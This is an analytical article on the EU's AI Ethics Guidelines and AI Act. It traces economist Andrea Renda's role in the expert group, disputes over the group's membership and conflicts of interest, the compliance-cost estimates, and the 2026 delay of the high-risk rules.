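In his February 2019 report, published between the two documents, Renda argued that the guidelines should identify which uses of AI were potentially problematic and which the EU should prohibit because they conflicted with its values and laws. His examples of uses to prohibit were lethal autonomous weapons and leaving certain life-or-death decisions entirely to algorithms. His "problematic" or "borderline" uses included predictive policing, social credit scoring and the untargeted use of facial recognition. The group could collect more of these cases through the European AI Alliance, and some could be explored in pilot tests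 or sandboxes.

Renda was asking for a category of prohibited uses two months after the group had removed it from the draft. But his list was milder than that of Metzinger, who wanted to prohibit social scoring by governments. Renda would have considered testing it under supervision. The group's call in June to ban mass scoring also went further than his report had. He wrote only that the guidelines "could include" the prohibitions, and since he assumed that the guidelines would remain voluntary, the prohibitions would not have had legal force by themselves.

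None of this shows what Renda said inside the group. Metzinger's published accounts do not mention him, and Renda does not seem to have commented on the alleged ultimatum.

### The make-up of the group

The dispute over red lines drew attention to the group's membership. EUobserver counted 26 representatives of business, 21 academics, six people from civil society and three from public agencies. That total of 56 exceeds the 52 members the Commission had appointed, most likely because EUobserver included people who joined later as replacements. In January 2022, EU commissioner Breton told parliament in answer to a question that the final membership was 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. Industry's share is 46 per cent by either count.

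*The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the expert group as dominated by industry. Industry did not have a majority, but it had about four times as many seats as civil society. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission had at first planned to include more civil society experts and fewer from companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only because one of its member unions withdrew. Its representative, Thiébault Weber, said the selection "was not a democratic process at all".

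Breton defended the balance by arguing that the group had to write about investment as well as ethics, so the Commission needed companies of different sizes and sectors. This argument is reasonable for the Policy Recommendations, much of which concerned industry, but weaker for the Ethics Guidelines, because the same people wrote them and few were ethicists.

Critics also thought that the formal categories understated industry's influence. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society representatives worked for institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Counting them with the 26 business representatives would give a majority of 35 out of 56, but it would also equate a professor whose university receives corporate grants with a company employee. Access Now, one of the group's sharpest internal critics, also took money from technology firms.

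### Renda's links to Google and his reply

Renda was one of the academics EUobserver named. He held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020, throughout the group's existence. His employer, CEPS, had dozens of corporate members, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and membership cost €15,000 a year. All three also took part in the task force that Renda chaired, and so in the discussions behind his February 2019 report.

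Renda told EUobserver that neither activity "really interfered" with his membership of the group. He said he had been "an independent member, and acted as such", and had contributed "very proactively" to its work. He also said that he had applied successfully for the chair, that Google had played no part in the selection, and that it had never interfered in his activities. He added that "as an academic" he did "not take sides with any private or public power". His description of himself as independent is consistent with the Commission having appointed him in a personal capacity, but does not prove it.

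Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money does not necessarily change anyone's opinion. But he argued that academics who are critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. As a result, the views of people who hold such posts will be over-represented in universities and among policy advisers, even though those people may be entirely sincere.

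Renda answered the charge that Google had influenced him, but not Abdalla's argument about self-selection, which would hold even if Google had never contacted Renda. That argument is about academics as a group, however, so it cannot show that any one of them is biased.

Renda's published positions do not settle the question either. Technology companies would probably have liked his preference for monitored self-regulation, his doubts about certification and his opposition to stricter rules on access to data. They would have been less happy with his support for strict liability for consumer products, which would have made it easier for customers to claim compensation. A regulation scholar with no corporate funding could easily have held the same mixture of views.

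Breton said the Commission had scrutinised the declarations of interest of everyone who applied in a personal capacity. But the Commission refused to show the declarations to EUobserver, saying they contained personal data. Outsiders in 2022 therefore could not tell whether Renda had declared the Google chair or, if he had, why the Commission considered it acceptable.

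## From the group's work to the AI Act

In February 2019 Renda advised the Commission against making the Ethics Guidelines binding for most AI. Two years later he led the study that estimated what binding rules would cost. The AI Act of 2024 turned much of the group's list of seven requirements into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The EU postponed those duties in July 2026, so companies do not have to comply with them as of December 2026.

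### Renda's case for waiting

In the CEPS Task Force report, Renda listed seven ways for the Commission to give the Ethics Guidelines some effect:

- Make certain principles mandatory, so that a breach is unlawful whether or not it does any harm.
- Presume that a company has acted unlawfully if it ignores certain principles, unless it can show otherwise.
- Reserve some public contracts for AI that meets the higher levels of his three-level scheme.
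- Require "algorithmic impact assessments" for problematic uses in specific sectors.
- Create an "EU AI mark" to certify that a system complies.
- Let industry work out how to comply over time, with the law as a backstop (co-regulation).
- Leave the matter to self-regulation and encourage companies to follow EU values.

He preferred a version of the last, "monitored self-regulation", in which the Commission would promote the Guidelines, watch what companies did, and consider co-regulation only if the results were poor. Until then, the binding rules for AI would be the principles at level 1 of his scheme and broad existing laws such as the GDPR and the EU's cybersecurity directive.

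Renda's main reason was that nobody knew how the market would develop. Most AI applications raised no significant ethical dilemma, so imposing the full Guidelines on all of them would be expensive and bring little benefit. Early standards could also lock developers into an inferior technology, because switching is expensive once everyone builds on a standard. Small firms might buy ready-made algorithms from large suppliers, who could spread the cost of compliance over many customers.

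Renda accepted that certification could help buyers who cannot judge an AI system. But consultancies and technology companies were already offering their own schemes, and he expected the Guidelines to give them a benchmark. This is the weakest part of his case, since some of those companies would be certifying products they also sold.

Renda was also unconvinced by the popular idea that AI rules could be "the new GDPR", a European law that the rest of the world would have to follow. The GDPR had applied for less than a year, and it was too early to tell whether it had become a global standard or how it had affected European competitiveness.

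Renda's plan needed time for monitoring, but the Commission outlined binding rules in its White Paper of February 2020, only ten months after the group published the Guidelines.

### From the Hamburg talk to the White Paper

By the summer of 2019 Renda expected more regulation than he had recommended. On 2 July, six days after the group released its Policy Recommendations, he spoke at a workshop in Hamburg. According to the host's summary, the University of Hamburg's *Professor Andrea Renda on trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2019), he said the Commission was preparing an "ambitious regulatory framework" that would cover data, liability and competition and lead to certification of Trustworthy AI. This prediction does not establish that he supported certification, but he also argued that legal uncertainty was holding AI back, which is a reason to want clearer rules of some kind.

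His academic writing from the period is mostly about the direction of AI policy. Renda (2020) complained in *Moral Machines*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, that governments had come to treat AI as an end in itself, and that in the race between the United States and China, military and security uses took priority over civilian ones that might do more for society and the environment. Another handbook chapter, *Europe*, is probably also his. It describes the EU's strategy as partly an attempt to raise the standards for access to its single market, and presents the Ethics Guidelines as the start of a "comprehensive, risk-based policy framework". This approach is close to the GDPR model he had doubted in 2019, but the chapter describes it as EU policy without recommending it.

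The White Paper proposed compulsory requirements only for high-risk AI, which it defined mainly as risky uses within risky sectors such as healthcare and transport. The five general requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Developers of other systems could apply for a voluntary label.

Two ethicists from the expert group, Metzinger and the Vienna philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. They said it had not waited for the group's final results or even sent members the White Paper, so they read about it in the press. They liked the idea of checking high-risk systems before they reach the market, but thought the division into high and low risk was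 too crude, because risks change over time and software moves easily from one sector to another. They also objected that the White Paper contained no position on autonomous weapons and no mention of the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

The ethicists' complaint about procedure is strong, since two of the group's four outputs appeared five months after the White Paper. On substance, they were treated less badly than they thought. The five requirements came from the group's seven, and the Commission's 2021 proposal replaced the sector test with a list of specific uses. Many others had also asked for a better definition of high risk, so that change was not due to the ethicists alone.

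### What the supporting study did

The Commission hired CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to prepare evidence for its impact assessment, the document in which it compares policy options before proposing a law. Renda led the project and was one of thirteen authors. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the risks of AI, compared policies in other countries, analysed the responses to the White Paper and estimated the cost of the new rules.

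They found strong evidence that some uses of AI could significantly affect every fundamental right in the EU's Charter. They also stressed that discrimination could do far-reaching harm even when nobody intended it. This was a change of emphasis from Renda's 2019 scheme, which had left accidental discrimination to liability rules.

For the consultation, the team analysed 6,667 free-text answers to 18 questions and 408 position papers. The definition of high risk attracted the most comment, and at least 74 of the papers called it unclear or in need of improvement. At least 23 per cent generally agreed with the proposed requirements and at least 12 per cent disagreed, while more than half did not mention them. Only about one paper in nine raised compliance costs. These figures cover only those who chose to respond, and respondents who did not mention a requirement did not necessarily agree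 with it.

The team based its cost estimate on a hypothetical average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. For each of the White Paper's five requirements, the team listed the tasks a company would have to do, took the time for each from standard tables used by the German government, and multiplied it by a wage of €32 an hour. It then added the cost of outside services and extra staff. Meeting the requirement for robustness and accuracy, for example, would take about 79 hours of work, or €2,533. Security testing would add €5,000, and a small share of a data scientist's time would add €3,200, for a total of €10,733.

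The five requirements together cost €29,277 a year, about 17 per cent of the system's development cost. The team cut this figure by 36 per cent for 2025, to about €18,600, because companies already do some of this work and would learn to do it more cheaply. It then assumed that 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk and used two forecasts of the market's size to estimate a total EU cost of between €347 million and €726 million in 2025. Having outside bodies check the systems would raise the higher figure to about €1.5 billion.

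Renda and colleagues acknowledged how uncertain their cost estimates were. Nobody knew what share of systems would be high-risk, and the team left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. Most experts at one of its workshops thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. On the other hand, the team estimated the cost of outside checks by assuming that every high-risk system would need one, whereas the Act lets most developers of stand-alone systems assess their own systems.

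The study estimated the cost of requirements that the Commission chose. An economist can do that without favouring the law, so the study does not show that Renda had come to support binding rules. The authors came closest to a verdict when they called the 17 per cent "a reasonable amount" and wrote that the negative effect on small firms "should not be overstated".

### The dispute over costs

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), the Commission's own quality-control body for impact assessments, initially gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion after its meeting of 16 December 2020. It wanted a clearer account of how the law would fit with planned rules on liability, a fuller set of options, and a firm justification for the Commission's plan to ban four practices. It also could not tell whether the costs would shut small firms out of the market.

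The Board approved a revised draft on 22 March 2021 but asked the Commission to explain "where and why" its costs differed from those in the supporting study. The Commission put the cost at only €6,000 to €7,000 per system, and most of the difference came from which costs it chose to count.

| Requirement | Supporting study's estimate | How the Commission treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Cost to the developer |
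| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Cost to the developer |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Cost to the developer |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Running cost for the organisation that uses the system |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Extra cost only for companies that do not already follow good practice |

The first three rows add up to nearly €10,800. The Commission rounded this down and then cut it by about a third to exclude work that companies would do anyway. Developers probably do already check whether their products work. But the Commission also left human oversight out of its total for the EU, and a hospital would still have to pay for that.

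In July 2021, Mueller published a much higher estimate for the Center for Data Innovation in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also calculated that compliance would reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent and could cost a small firm with a high-risk product up to €400,000. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which Tech Monitor describes as a "pro-industry US think tank".

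In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that the Center had misused CEPS's data by applying the 17 per cent to all AI spending, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and by ignoring what companies already did. The Center had also counted whole sectors, such as education, as high-risk, when the proposal covered only certain uses within them, such as assessing students.

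The tables in the supporting study confirm CEPS's point. The study's highest EU estimates for 2021 to 2025, which cover every AI system and make no allowance for existing practice, total about €31 billion. If the estimates cover only high-risk systems and allow for existing practice, the total for the same years is about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with outside checks.

CEPS's argument was weaker for small firms. The supporting study had estimated that a new quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control its products, would cost up to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center was therefore right that a firm without such a system could spend about €400,000. The study also contained a better answer, an industry expert's estimate of €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation with 100 employees.

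The reply does not mention Renda by name, so it is evidence of CEPS's position more than of his. CEPS conceded that the true costs could be higher or lower than its estimate. Haataja and Bryson also examined both sides' figures in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, concentrating on individual organisations. A figure of €31 billion reappeared in March 2026 in the headline of an article by Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, but it is unclear whether the figure came from the Center.

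### How the seven requirements became law

The Act follows the method of EU product-safety law, in which legislation sets general requirements and technical standards supply the detail. In a 2019 report, Renda listed this method among the options for AI policy and called it the clearest example of flexible regulation. But the EU had used it for products since the 1980s, so the Commission could have adopted it without his report.

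Most of the group's seven requirements have a counterpart among the duties for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the Ethics Guidelines | Binding counterpart in the Act | What the Act leaves voluntary or to other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Oversight (Articles 14 and 26); rights assessments by some users (Article 27) | Wider aims of supporting people's autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Little |
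| Privacy and data governance | Quality of data (Article 10) | Privacy, mainly under the GDPR |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13); explanations of some decisions (Article 86) | Fuller explanations than these articles require |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); accessibility (Article 16) | Inclusive design and involving the people affected |
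| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No general requirement | Codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Quality management (Article 17); assessment before sale (Article 43); incident reports (Article 73) | Compensation, under liability law |

Article 50 adds some disclosure duties that apply beyond high-risk AI. Chatbots, for example, must generally make clear that they are not human, as the group had recommended.

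Human oversight is the clearest case of an ethical requirement becoming law. The hospital tool that looks for tumours is a medical device, and the Act treats AI in such a device as high-risk if the device needs outside assessment. Under Article 14, the developer must build the tool so that a doctor can understand its limits, notice when staff are relying on it too much, disregard its results and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. ALTAI includes some of the same points, but a breach of the Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

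Like Renda's scheme, the Act does not require people to approve every result. The Act's one exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Commission left environmental wellbeing out of the binding requirements because it considered the idea too vague for a legal act and too difficult to put into practice. Article 95 instead encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can include targets for energy-efficient programming. If the developer of the tumour tool chose a model that used ten times as much electricity as an equally accurate rival, that choice alone would not breach the Act's high-risk requirements. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, do have to document energy consumption.

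This resembles Renda's level 3, which included a low carbon footprint and was optional for most companies. But the Act has no equivalent of his exception for AI that public authorities buy. The Commission also gave a different reason from Renda, who saw sustainability as a policy goal beyond the legal minimum.

Recital 27 of the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, mentions the group and lists all seven requirements. It calls them "non-binding ethical principles", encourages developers to apply them where possible and makes them a basis for the voluntary codes. The Guidelines therefore still have a role for AI that is not high-risk, but only as advice.

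The Act also has the red lines that the Guidelines lacked. As adopted, Article 5 banned eight practices:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from profiling alone
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions
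- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

The AI Act's bans almost reverse the way Renda sorted his examples in 2019. He wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons and leaving life-or-death decisions to algorithms. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military systems, and it has no specific ban on leaving life-or-death decisions to algorithms. It does ban social scoring, predictive policing and untargeted facial recognition, each at least in part, though he had called them problematic or borderline.

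### The Act in December 2026

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a year later for AI built into regulated products.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December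 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

The Omnibus tightened parts of the Act as well. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited categories and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The Omnibus also gives companies more scope to process personal data to detect bias, which could help the tumour tool's developer check whether the tool misses more cancers in some ethnic groups. White & Case adds that some categories of business face lighter requirements.

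Renda's earlier arguments don't show whether he supports the delay. His 2019 warnings about compliance costs and premature standards suggest he would. But he had also said in Hamburg that legal uncertainty was holding AI back, and companies that had prepared for August 2026 now had to plan for a different date.

Because of the postponement, Article 14 will not apply to a new tumour tool at the hospital until August 2028, more than nine years after the group published its Guidelines. In the meantime, the GDPR and medical device rules still bind the developer and the hospital, but using ALTAI to check human oversight remains voluntary.
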